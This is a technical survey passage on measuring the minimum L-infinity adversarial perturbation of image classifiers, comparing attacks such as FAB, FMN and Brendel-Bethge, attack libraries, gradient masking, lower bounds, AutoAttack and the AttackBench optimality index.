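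Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with one that takes repeated gradient-sign steps of 1/256, for which they searched over $\varepsilon$ to find the smallest size that worked. They ran targeted attacks and reported mean L-infinity sizes for the easiest target class, an average one and the hardest. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed 0.013 for an average target and 0.019 for the hardest, against 0.014 and 0.023 for the gradient-sign search. For the easiest target, which comes closest to the untargeted minimum, the gradient-sign search found smaller perturbations (0.0078 against 0.0092), even though it takes less computation.

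On ImageNet, untargeted perturbations averaged 0.004 with both methods. Carlini and Wagner rounded their adversarial images to whole 8-bit values, and 0.004 is one 8-bit step, so we can't tell from this result which method would have found the smaller perturbation without rounding. Carlini and Wagner's attack did better when the target was the least likely class. It averaged 0.01 and always succeeded, while the gradient-sign search averaged 0.03 and succeeded on 98% of images. Its main contribution was therefore to targeted attacks, which matter less for finding the minimum perturbation.

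### Brendel and Bethge: following the boundary inwards

All the methods so far start at or near the original image, where a confident model may have gradients that are close to zero or misleading. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), usually called the Brendel-Bethge attack, instead starts from a different image that the model already assigns to another class. The paper's experiments used the closest such image in the dataset, by L2 distance. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line between this image and the original finds a point near the decision boundary, and the algorithm then follows the boundary towards the original.

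Each step $s$ from the current point $\tilde{x}$ is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_s \|\tilde{x} + s - x\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \cdot s = c, \quad \|s\|_2^2 \le \rho, \quad \tilde{x}+s \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here $b$ is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores, and $c$ is the change that would bring that difference to zero if the network were linear. The first condition therefore keeps the next point approximately on the boundary. The limit $\rho$ keeps the step short enough for the linear approximation to hold, and it is the only setting that needs tuning. Among the steps that meet these conditions, the algorithm takes the one that ends closest to the original image.

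The original comparison used six models and 1,000 images per model, with five repetitions and a range of settings for each attack on each image. For L-infinity, Brendel and colleagues reported accuracy at one fixed perturbation size per model, but no median perturbation sizes. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.0006 (about 0.15/255), accuracy was 37.0% under their untargeted attack and 51.0% under PGD. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, with a limit of 0.33, the figures were 49.1% and 60.1%. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 model, with a limit of 0.03, they were 57.0% and 57.1%.

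The same paper reports its medians for L2. On the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, the L2 version of the attack reached a median perturbation of 1.15, against 3.24 for the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner. The gap is smaller for L-infinity, where PGD is a much stronger competitor. The repetitions also improved the results. With a single run and one setting, the attack's performance fell by 15% to 19%, about as much as its competitors' did.

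### FAB: a pull back to the original

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) starts from the same linear approximation as DeepFool but keeps referring back to the original image. At the current point $x^{(i)}$, it finds the flat boundary that looks nearest. It then computes two shortest moves onto that boundary, $\delta^{(i)}$ from the current point and $\delta_{\text{orig}}$ from the original image. Both respect the limits on pixel values, using the exact solution by sorting that Hein and Andriushchenko derived for linear models. DeepFool ignores the limits and clips afterwards. The next point combines the two moves:

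$$x^{(i+1)} = \mathrm{clip}\left[(1-\alpha)\left(x^{(i)} + \eta\,\delta^{(i)}\right) + \alpha\left(x + \eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}}\right)\right].$$

The weight $\alpha$ on the original image's projection is $\|\delta^{(i)}\| / (\|\delta^{(i)}\| + \|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|)$, capped at 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. If the current point is 0.01 from the approximate boundary and the original is 0.04 from it, the ratio is 0.2, so the cap reduces the weight to 0.1. The weight shrinks as the current point nears the boundary, because the linear approximation is made at that point and is less reliable further away. The factor $\eta$, set to 1.05, makes the step go slightly past the boundary.

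When the model misclassifies the new point, FAB stores the point if it is the closest so far. It then moves 10% of the way back to the original, which shrinks a perturbation from 0.050 to 0.045, and the iterations resume from there. After the last iteration, FAB refines the best result along the straight line to the original. If the correct class leads by 0.3 at the original and trails by 0.1 at the adversarial image, a linear model would have its boundary three quarters of the way from the original to the adversarial image, so FAB tests that point. It repeats this three times.

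Each iteration of Croce and Hein's FAB attack needs two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, while PGD needs one of each. The untargeted version also needs the gradient of every class's score, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Croce and Hein therefore offer a version that considers one likely rival class per run, though any misclassification still counts as a success.

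Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, each tested at five L-infinity perturbation sizes, FAB with 100 starting points left an average robust accuracy of 45.47%, compared with 46.07% for PGD and 58.81% for DeepFool. The gap between FAB and PGD was much larger on some individual models, and either attack could be the stronger one. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, a single run of FAB left 23.8%, while 100 runs of PGD left 29.6%. On the adversarially trained MNIST model at 0.325, 100 runs of FAB left 81.3%, while 100 runs of PGD left 64.7%. PGD was also slightly better on a reduced version of ImageNet, leaving an average of 26.91% compared with 27.83% for FAB. Any one of these attacks can therefore overstate the minimum perturbation on a model where another works better.

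### FMN: adjusting the limit at every step

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) combines the two strategies. It takes the same kind of steps as PGD but changes the permitted size $\varepsilon$ after each step, so it does not have to finish a whole attack at one size before trying the next. Let $L$ be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. It is positive while the model is right and negative once the model is wrong. Starting from $\delta_0 = 0$, the untargeted L-infinity version that Pintor and colleagues describe repeats these steps for $k = 1, \ldots, K$:

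1. Compute the margin $L$ at $x + \delta_{k-1}$ and its gradient $g = \nabla L$.
2. If the model is still right and no earlier point has fooled it, estimate the distance to the boundary with the linear formula: $\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_\infty + L/\|g\|_1$.
3. If the model is right but an earlier point did fool it, allow slightly more: $\varepsilon_k = \varepsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k)$.
4. If the model is wrong, store $\delta_{k-1}$ as the best perturbation $\delta^\star$ unless a smaller one is already stored. Then allow less: $\varepsilon_k = \min\left(\varepsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\, \|\delta^\star\|_\infty\right)$.
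5. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin: $\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} - \alpha_k\, g/\|g\|_2$.
6. Project the result onto the current size by cutting every entry of $\delta_k$ back to between $-\varepsilon_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$. Then clip the pixel values of $x+\delta_k$ to between 0 and 1.

Both step sizes decay along a cosine curve. For the size of the limit's adjustments,

$$\gamma_k = \gamma_K + \tfrac{1}{2}(\gamma_0 - \gamma_K)\left(1 + \cos\frac{k\pi}{K}\right),$$

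and $\alpha_k$ follows the same formula with its own start and end values. Early adjustments are large and later ones small, so the limit swings back and forth across the boundary by less and less. After $K$ iterations the algorithm returns $\delta^\star$.

The gradient step in L-infinity runs is much longer than it needs to be. Pintor and colleagues start its L2 length, $\alpha$, at 10, 100 or 1,000. If the gradient is equally large at all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 10 changes each value by 0.18, several times a typical limit $\varepsilon$. The projection then cuts each change back to $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, which gives the same pattern as a gradient-sign step.

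An invented example with two mid-grey pixels shows how the limit moves. Let the margin be

$$L = 0.12 - 2\delta_1 - \delta_2 - 10\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

Raising either pixel lowers the margin, so the smallest successful perturbation raises both equally. Solving $0.12 - 3\varepsilon - 10\varepsilon^2 = 0$ gives a minimum of 0.0357. If FMN runs for five iterations, with $\gamma$ decaying from 0.3 to 0.0001 and $\alpha$ starting at 10, both pixels have risen by exactly the current limit after each projection.

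| Iteration | Margin at the start | $\gamma_k$ | What happens | New limit $\varepsilon_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1200 | not used | Linear estimate: 0 + 0.12/3 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | −0.0160 | 0.196 | Success: store 0.0400, shrink | 0.0321 |
| 3 | 0.0132 | 0.104 | Failure: grow | 0.0355 |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.029 | Failure: grow | 0.0365 |
| 5 | −0.0028 | 0.0001 | Success: store 0.0365, shrink | 0.0365 |

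The linear estimate in the first iteration is too large because the margin falls faster as both pixels rise. The second iteration shrinks the limit too far, and the next two bring it back. The result of 0.0365 is 2% above the true minimum. With more iterations, $\gamma$ would decay more slowly and the limit would cross the boundary more often, each time by less.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with FAB and the Brendel-Bethge attack on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images from each dataset. Each run had 1,000 queries (forward passes). The table shows the median L-infinity perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks on four of these models. The first figure in each cell uses the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image, and the second uses the same settings for all images.

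| Model | FAB | Brendel-Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 0.033 / 0.038 | 0.032 / 0.044 | 0.032 / 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with extra unlabelled images | 0.043 / 0.052 | 0.041 / 0.054 | 0.040 / 0.042 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on L2 perturbations | 0.025 / 0.029 | 0.024 / 0.029 | 0.024 / 0.024 |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.337 / 0.365 | 0.330 / 0.336 | 0.339 / 0.357 |

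The three attacks are nearly equal when settings are chosen separately for each image, but this uses 10 to 16 times the nominal 1,000 queries. FMN's advantage on CIFAR-10 is that it loses little when the same settings are used for every image. On the second CIFAR-10 model, its median perturbation rises from 0.040 to 0.042, while the Brendel-Bethge attack's rises from 0.041 to 0.054. On the MNIST model, the Brendel-Bethge attack found smaller perturbations with both ways of choosing settings. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hinder FMN's first steps on that model.

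FMN was also faster. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it needed 22 queries on average to come within 10% of the perturbation size found with 1,000 queries, while the Brendel-Bethge attack needed 20 and FAB needed 50. Each query took about 25 milliseconds for FMN, 61 for Brendel-Bethge and 85 for FAB. These figures imply that the Brendel-Bethge attack took a little over twice as long as FMN to get that close, and FAB nearly eight times as long.

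A smaller test compared FMN with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet models, with 1,000 images and 1,000 queries each. At a perturbation limit of 0.0004, about a tenth of an 8-bit step, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of images with a ResNet-18 and PGD on 51.0%, while both succeeded on 49.0% with VGG16. FMN's single run also gave a perturbation size for each image.

### Which methods remain in use

These comparisons date from 2015 to 2021, and most of the winning attacks have since been replaced. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of minimum-norm attacks that includes three for L-infinity: FMN, primal-dual proximal gradient descent, and a new version of APGD. The pool omits DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Brendel-Bethge attack and FAB. However, the version of FAB that targets one rival class at a time is still one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which Reznik and colleagues used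 in 2026. Two of the other three are versions of APGD.

The new version of APGD, APGD<sub>min</sub>, doesn't need the binary search. It keeps APGD's reviews of progress and its restarts from the best point, but it takes its first limit from the linear formula, then shrinks or expands that limit as FMN does and scales the step size with it. Scionis and colleagues used a program to divide 4,000 queries among the L-infinity attacks to get the smallest perturbations. The program gave 800 queries to FMN and 3,200 to APGD<sub>min</sub>.

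## Computing it with an attack library, and how far to trust the result

Researchers usually take these attacks from open-source libraries, which differ in how well they support measuring the minimum.

### Four libraries

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) built the Foolbox library on the view that the minimum perturbation is the most comparable measure of robustness. They define a model's robustness as the minimum perturbation averaged over many images. Finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, so they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found. In the 2017 version, even the fast gradient sign method searched for the smallest step that changed the model's classification.

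Foolbox 3, the current version, is a 2020 rewrite that lets one implementation of an attack work in several machine-learning frameworks (*Foolbox Native*, 2020). Its documentation lists three gradient-based attacks that minimise the L-infinity size of the perturbation: DeepFool, the Brendel-Bethge attack and FMN. Foolbox's Carlini-Wagner attack covers only L2, and the list does not include FAB.

Development of Foolbox has nearly stopped. Its developers test the newest release, 3.3.4, with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3, though they expect newer versions to work. According to Ecosyste.ms' statistics page *JOSS*, that release was more than two years old in June 2026, and nobody had committed code in the previous year. People still downloaded the package 13,827 times in a month.

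The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes an L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted classes. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, found many of ART's attacks unsuitable for estimating the minimum perturbation. The PGD variants and AutoAttack used the full permitted perturbation size instead of stopping when the class changed. DeepFool and NewtonFool, another iterative attack, often returned large perturbations. ART's Empirical Robustness metric is meant to stop attacks early, but it worked only with repeated gradient-sign steps, and other attacks found smaller perturbations. HopSkipJump and the Carlini-Wagner attack did better. This L-infinity comparison used 20 images and one standard CIFAR-10 model, which is too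 small a test to rank the attacks but is a reason to check an implementation before relying on it.

Torchattacks works only with PyTorch. The code sample on *adversarial-attacks-pytorch*, a page that compares Torchattacks with Foolbox, sets PGD's perturbation limit to 8/255 when creating the attack. Finding the minimum perturbation with a fixed-limit attack like this requires a binary search over the limit.

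Scionis and colleagues took the existing attacks for their 2026 experiments from Adversarial Library. For L-infinity, these were FMN and primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), which adjusts the balance between perturbation size and misclassification as it runs. Adversarial Library is the one of the four libraries with evidence of recent use in minimum-norm research.

### One measurement in Foolbox

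Suppose we want the minimum perturbations of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The network was trained on normalised pixels, with a fixed mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by a fixed standard deviation. An official Foolbox example, *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, passes these means (0.485, 0.456 and 0.406) and standard deviations (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225) to the library as preprocessing settings, and sets the pixel bounds to 0 and 1. Foolbox wraps the model so that normalisation happens inside it, which means the attack changes ordinary pixel values from 0 to 1 and the perturbation sizes are in those units.

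The example also puts the network in evaluation mode, which turns off random operations used only in training. Foolbox's *FAQ* lists mismatched preprocessing and randomness in the model as reasons a user's own model may correctly classify a supposedly adversarial image.

The next step is to measure clean accuracy through the wrapped model. The example uses 16 images, which is too few for a precise figure but enough to catch a gross mistake. If accuracy on a larger sample is well below the published figure, the preprocessing or the labels are probably wrong. Images the model misclassifies have a minimum perturbation of 0. The FAQ, written for an older version, describes attacks that skip these images and return them unchanged with distance 0, but setting the zeros explicitly is safer.

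We then create an FMN attack and give it the wrapped model, the images and the correct labels, with `epsilons=None`, which means no limit on perturbation size. SecML, another library that can call Foolbox, treats this setting as an infinite maximum distance. Foolbox's official example instead uses PGD, which needs a separate run for each of the 13 sizes it tests from 0 to 1. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks* explains that a minimum-norm attack runs only once, however many sizes the user lists, because Foolbox compares the one result with each size.

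The attack returns raw images, clipped images and success flags. The raw images are the ones the attack found. Foolbox makes the clipped images by cutting each perturbation back to the requested size, and the flags record whether the model still misclassifies them. For example, if the attack finds a perturbation of 6/255 and the user asked for 4/255, the raw image has the 6/255 perturbation, while the clipped image has one of at most 4/255 and may no longer cause an error. With no size limit, the two images are the same, and the flag records only whether the model misclassifies that image.

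Recomputing the sizes independently takes little time. We subtract each original from its adversarial version, take the largest absolute difference over all pixels and channels, and run the model again on the returned images to confirm it misclassifies them. The official example does this for its PGD results.

Finally, we repeat the attack step with the Brendel-Bethge attack and DeepFool, and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image rather than choosing one attack for all images. Suppose FMN finds 4/255 and 7/255 on two images, while the Brendel-Bethge attack finds 6/255 and 5/255. Each attack averages 5.5/255, but the smallest perturbations, 4/255 and 5/255, average 4.5/255. If an attack fails on an image, we count its perturbation size for that image as infinite.

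Rauber and colleagues ask Foolbox users to report the library version, the images, the attacks, any non-default settings, the definition of success and the distance measure. The version matters because the same attack can give different results when the second part of the version number changes.

### Mistakes that change the answer

A user who normalises the images before passing them to Foolbox gets perturbation sizes in the wrong units. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.229 turns a change of 1/255 in the red channel into 0.017, so the model appears about 4.4 times as robust as it is. Since version 3.3.3, according to release notes on Safety CLI, Foolbox's attacks have checked that their inputs lie within the declared bounds. This check catches normalised images if the bounds are 0 and 1, but not if the user has widened the bounds to fit the images.

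Rounding can erase a perturbation. In the ImageNet test described earlier, FMN made an ordinary model misclassify more than half of the images by changing pixel values by at most about a tenth of an 8-bit step. Saving such an image as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds every value back to the original. Rounding also changes the size of larger perturbations. Changes of 2.4/255 become 2/255, which may no longer be enough to cause an error, and changes of 2.6/255 become 3/255. The unrounded size shows where the model's decision boundary lies, while the rounded size is what an attacker could store in a file. Researchers can report either, as long as they specify which and check that the rounded images still cause errors.

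To measure unrounded perturbation sizes, an attack also needs steps much smaller than 1/255. When Siedel and colleagues ran PGD with coarse steps and stopped at the first misclassification, the sizes they measured clustered at a few values and were too large. They settled on steps of 0.0003, about a thirteenth of an 8-bit step.

Leaving failed attacks out of an average can make a weak attack look strong. Suppose attack A succeeds on all 100 test images with an average perturbation size of 10/255, while attack B succeeds only on the 50 easiest, with an average of 5/255. If we drop B's failures, B appears to find perturbations half as large as A's. Counting failures as infinite and taking the median avoids this problem, provided the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. When Siedel and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model in L2, their attacks failed on 4% of images, and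 they assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image. This keeps the mean finite, but nobody has found a perturbation of that size that works on those images.

An attack with too few steps stops before it has found the smallest perturbation it could reach. Foolbox runs FMN for 100 steps by default, with an initial step length of 1. Pintor and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries and started their L-infinity runs with step lengths of 10, 100 or 1,000, so Foolbox's defaults do not reproduce their experiment. If doubling the number of steps lowers the median perturbation size, the first run was too short. Otherwise, the attack may have converged, though possibly only to a local minimum.

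### What attacks and proofs can establish

Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum perturbation size, however crude its search, and anyone can check the perturbation it found. The smallest result from several attacks is also an upper bound, at least as tight as that from any one of them. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound, because a better search might have succeeded.

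Formal verification can give a lower bound on the minimum perturbation. A verifier tries to prove that no perturbation within a given size changes the model's answer. If it proves this for 2/255 and an attack succeeds at 3/255, the minimum lies between the two.

One simple verification method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It starts with the range each pixel can take, computes the range of every unit in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the class scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, no perturbation in the range can succeed.

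These ranges are often too wide, because the calculation ignores connections between units. Consider a model with one pixel of value 0.5. Two units both copy the pixel, and the model adds the first copy to 0.1 and subtracts the second. The score is always 0.1, so no perturbation can ever make it negative. But if the pixel can move by $t$, the verifier knows only that each copy lies between $0.5-t$ and $0.5+t$. Its lowest possible score is

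$$0.1 + (0.5 - t) - (0.5 + t) = 0.1 - 2t,$$

and it can prove the answer safe only for $t$ below 0.05. The bound is valid but far from the truth. In a deep network the ranges can widen at every layer.

The exact methods described earlier track these connections and find the true minimum, but only for small networks. For large networks, researchers must accept looser bounds or train the model to be easy to verify. Some papers on such models plot the share of images with proven robustness at each perturbation size. Siedel and colleagues point out that this plot can serve as a distribution of lower bounds, just as a robustness curve computed with attacks gives one of upper bounds.

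### Gradient masking

A gradient-based attack can miss a nearby adversarial image because the gradient carries no useful information, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a model rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Every gradient-based attack may then return a large minimum perturbation, or none at all, even though the decision boundary may be about as close as it was without the rounding.

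Masking can also arise without a deliberate defence. In the experiment by Croce and Hein described earlier, large scores alone made PGD greatly overestimate a network's robustness.

One remedy is to take gradients from a different model. Rauber and colleagues included a wrapper in Foolbox that combines one model's predictions with another's gradients. For the rounding model, we could use the gradients of the same network without its rounding step, and test every candidate image on the full model. Another is to use an attack that needs no gradients, such as HopSkipJump. If it finds smaller perturbations than the gradient-based attacks, the gradients are probably misleading.

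Running the attack at a very large perturbation size is another way to test it. At an L-infinity size of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform mid-grey, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The model gives the same answer for all these grey images, so on CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set, true robust accuracy at this size can't exceed 10%. If an attack leaves 40% of images correctly classified at 0.5, it has missed errors that exist. The official Foolbox example includes 0.5 and 1 among its sizes, so the same script can run this test.

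### Measuring from both sides

Siedel and colleagues tried to find upper and lower bounds on the minimum perturbation for 500 CIFAR-10 images, using two wide residual networks. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained on heavily varied images, including blended images and images with random noise. Neither network had adversarial training. The researchers also tested an adversarially trained model, but only in L2.

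For the L-infinity upper bound, they repeated single PGD steps of 0.0003 until the class changed, ran HopSkipJump as a second attack, and kept the smaller distance for each image. They estimated the lower bound with CLEVER, which divides the margin by the steepest gradient near the image, as in the guarantee by Hein and Andriushchenko. CLEVER only estimates that gradient, by sampling random points around the image, recording the largest gradient in each batch, and fitting a statistical distribution to those values, so the result is not a proven lower bound.

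On the standard model, the mean attack distance was 0.0052 (about 1.3/255) and the mean CLEVER score was 0.0042 (about 1.1/255). About 15% of the individual scores were higher than the distance at which an attack had already succeeded, so they could not be valid lower bounds. The small gap between the means is therefore not reliable evidence of a tight bracket. On the model trained with varied images, 54% of the scores were invalid, and the mean score of 0.0128 exceeded the mean attack distance of 0.0102.

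These error rates are lower bounds. A CLEVER score between the true minimum and the attack distance is also wrong, but the comparison can't detect it. Siedel and colleagues suggest that the second model did worse because its training had made it resistant to random noise. CLEVER samples only random points, where such a model may be much smoother than it is in the direction of an attack.

Using more samples produced fewer invalid scores but took much longer. In L2 on the standard model, the share of invalid scores fell from 37% with 5 samples in each of 5 batches to 15% with 1,024 samples in each of 500 batches. The time for 500 images rose from about 15 minutes to 18.5 hours. The study therefore gives trustworthy upper bounds but unreliable lower bounds, and it concludes that a dependable lower bound requires verification with guarantees.

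### AutoAttack

Without a usable lower bound, the best safeguard against an overestimate is to run several different attacks. AutoAttack runs a fixed sequence of four at one perturbation size, with no settings to tune: APGD with the ordinary loss, APGD with a second loss, FAB, and Square. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids the problem with large scores. If $z_y$ is the correct class's score and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the untargeted version is

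$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Dividing every score by a million scales the numerator and the denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. The Square attack tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. It uses only the scores, so it can succeed when masking defeats the other three attacks.

How much computation AutoAttack needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues counted its forward and backward passes at the usual perturbation sizes, and for L-infinity the average per image ranged from 192 on one weak model to 6,691 on a strong one. Weak models need fewer passes because AutoAttack stops testing an image once one of its attacks succeeds. AutoAttack reports robust accuracy at a single perturbation size and does not find minimum perturbations. It also does not indicate how much a better search could lower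 that accuracy.

### The attack frontier and the optimality index

AttackBench measures how close an attack comes to the best result available. It runs a pool of attacks on the same images and keeps the smallest perturbation for each image, as Rauber and colleagues had recommended. The robustness curve drawn from these perturbations is called the attack frontier. The curve for any single attack in the pool lies on or above the frontier.

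The optimality index turns the gap between the two curves into one number. Let $\rho(0)$ be the model's clean accuracy, and let $\varepsilon_{\min}$ be the size at which the frontier reaches zero. Let $A_a$ be the area under the attack's curve up to that size, and $A^\star$ the area under the frontier. The index for one model is

$$\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A^\star}.$$

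An attack on the frontier gets 1, and an attack that never succeeds gets 0.

The area under the frontier is the average of the smallest perturbation sizes, counting misclassified images as zero. The area under one attack's curve is the average of the sizes that attack finds, counting anything above $\varepsilon_{\min}$ as $\varepsilon_{\min}$. For example, if a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest perturbations in the pool are 2/255 and 4/255, the frontier's area is 3/255 and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 4/255. An attack that finds perturbations of 3/255 and 4/255 has an area of 3.5/255 and an index of (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 0.5.

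On real models the index is usually close to 1, and small differences are easier to judge when converted to distances. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, the frontier reaches zero at 40/255 and the average smallest perturbation is 10/255. The denominator is then 36/255 − 10/255 = 26/255. An attack with an index of 99% overstates the average by 1% of the denominator, or 0.26/255, which is 2.6% of the average.

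The index measures how close an attack comes to the best results in the pool, which may be far from the true minimum. Suppose every attack finds perturbations of size 8/255 on half the images and 16/255 on the rest, while the true minimums are 4/255 and 8/255. Every attack has an index of 100%, although its perturbations are twice as large as they need to be. Adding a stronger attack to the pool would lower all their indices without changing their perturbations.

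### The 2026 ensembles

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the index to build ensembles of attacks. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They chose the ensembles using 17 of the models and held back the other 13 to check that the ensembles generalized.

For L-infinity, the pool contained FMN, PDPGD and APGD<sub>min</sub>, the minimum-norm version of APGD. APGD<sub>min</sub> used either the ordinary loss or the difference of logits ratio. Each attack could also start from five random points or target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Any misclassification counted as a success, even in a targeted run. Every run was limited to 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, because forward and backward passes were counted separately.

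A greedy algorithm then divided a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among the attacks. It started with no attacks and, at each stage, either added one or gave more queries to one already chosen, whichever raised the average index most per extra query. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same runs later.

Of the 12,000-query budget, 7,500 queries went to APGD<sub>min</sub>, 3,500 to PDPGD and 1,000 to FMN. Repeated runs from random starting points used 8,700 queries, nearly three quarters of the total. Once an attack had run for several hundred steps, restarting from another point usually helped more than continuing.

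Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with these ensembles by running it at ten perturbation sizes for each model and joining the results with straight lines. In L-infinity, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index on 10 of the 13 held-out models. The average index was 99.57% for the ensemble and 99.23% for AutoAttack. The ensemble's largest lead was about one percentage point, on an ImageNet model. These differences are small enough that approximating AutoAttack's results with straight lines could affect the comparison for some models.

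At the customary fixed sizes, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, AutoAttack was slightly stronger. The ensemble matched or beat it on 5 of the 13 held-out models, and left robust accuracy 0.2 percentage points higher on average. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack left 32.2% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 33.1%. AutoAttack also used fewer queries at these sizes. The ensemble is the better choice for finding minimum perturbations or a whole curve, but AutoAttack remains a good choice for measuring robust accuracy at a single size.

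Tripling the query budget from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the ensemble's average index on the held-out models only from 99.29% to 99.57%. The smaller budget is therefore nearly as good by this measure, and Scionis and colleagues suggest using it to save work. They would reject a new model without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. This argument is sound for this ensemble, but a stronger attack could lower the established model's curve below the new model's, since both curves are upper bounds.

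All the attacks in the pool are white-box and rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not reliably evaluate models that hide their gradients or contain steps without useful gradients. For such a model, a high index might only mean that all the attacks failed in the same way. Adding a gradient-free attack to the pool would test for this. The frontier can include any kind of attack because it needs only a perturbation size for each image.

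## What perturbation size adds to accuracy, and what it leaves out

Two models with the same clean accuracy can differ in how close their correctly classified images are to being misclassified. The size of the minimum perturbation measures that closeness.

### From individual minimums to a curve

The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against $\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy is the share of images whose minimum perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$. With $n$ test images, the curve starts at the clean accuracy and drops by $1/n$ at each image's minimum perturbation, so the list of minimum perturbations gives the whole curve, including robust accuracy at 8/255.

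For example, take two models tested on the same five images, with these minimums in units of 1/255:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4.8 |

Both models misclassify only image 1, so both have 80% clean accuracy. Their robust accuracy depends on the size we choose:

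| Size (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

B is more accurate at size 2, A at size 4, and B again at size 8. A has the larger median and B the larger mean. The median is the size at which the accuracy curve falls below 50%, and the mean is the area under the curve, which for A is 80% × 1 + 60% × 4 = 3.2. A few images with very large minimums can raise the mean a lot but leave the median unchanged. The median can therefore miss differences in robustness, since B's would still be 3 if its two best images had minimums of 4 instead of 9.

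Both averages count image 1 as zero. Some researchers average only over the images that a model classifies correctly, which can raise a model's score when it makes more mistakes. Suppose model C matches A except that it also misclassifies image 2. Its minimums are 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5, so it does no better than A on any image. But its average over correctly classified images is 5, while A's is 4, because only A's average includes image 2, which is difficult. Counting errors as zero gives 3.2 for A and 3.0 for C. We could also compare the models only on images that both classify correctly. Both would then average 5, which correctly shows that they are equally robust on those images but leaves out A's higher accuracy.

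### Rankings change with the size

Real models' curves cross too. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used PGD to measure the curves of small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how they were trained. Converted from error rates, their results at three common sizes are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
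| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training produced the best model at a perturbation size of 1/255 but the worst of the four robust models at 8/255. Testing only one of these sizes could therefore have supported either conclusion, depending on the size. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 reported results at a single size.

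Testing at a single size also lets developers optimize for that size. A training method can push many images' minimum perturbations just past it without making the model much more robust to larger perturbations. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, Risse and colleagues found curves whose slope changed near 0.1, the size used in training. They suggested that this could be a sign of overfitting to that size.

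Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) found that rankings of larger models were also unstable. They ranked 10 ImageNet models with AutoAttack at ten L-infinity sizes, and every model moved by at least two places. But they reported only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves crossed beyond the customary size of 4/255, and one pair seems too few to move all ten models.

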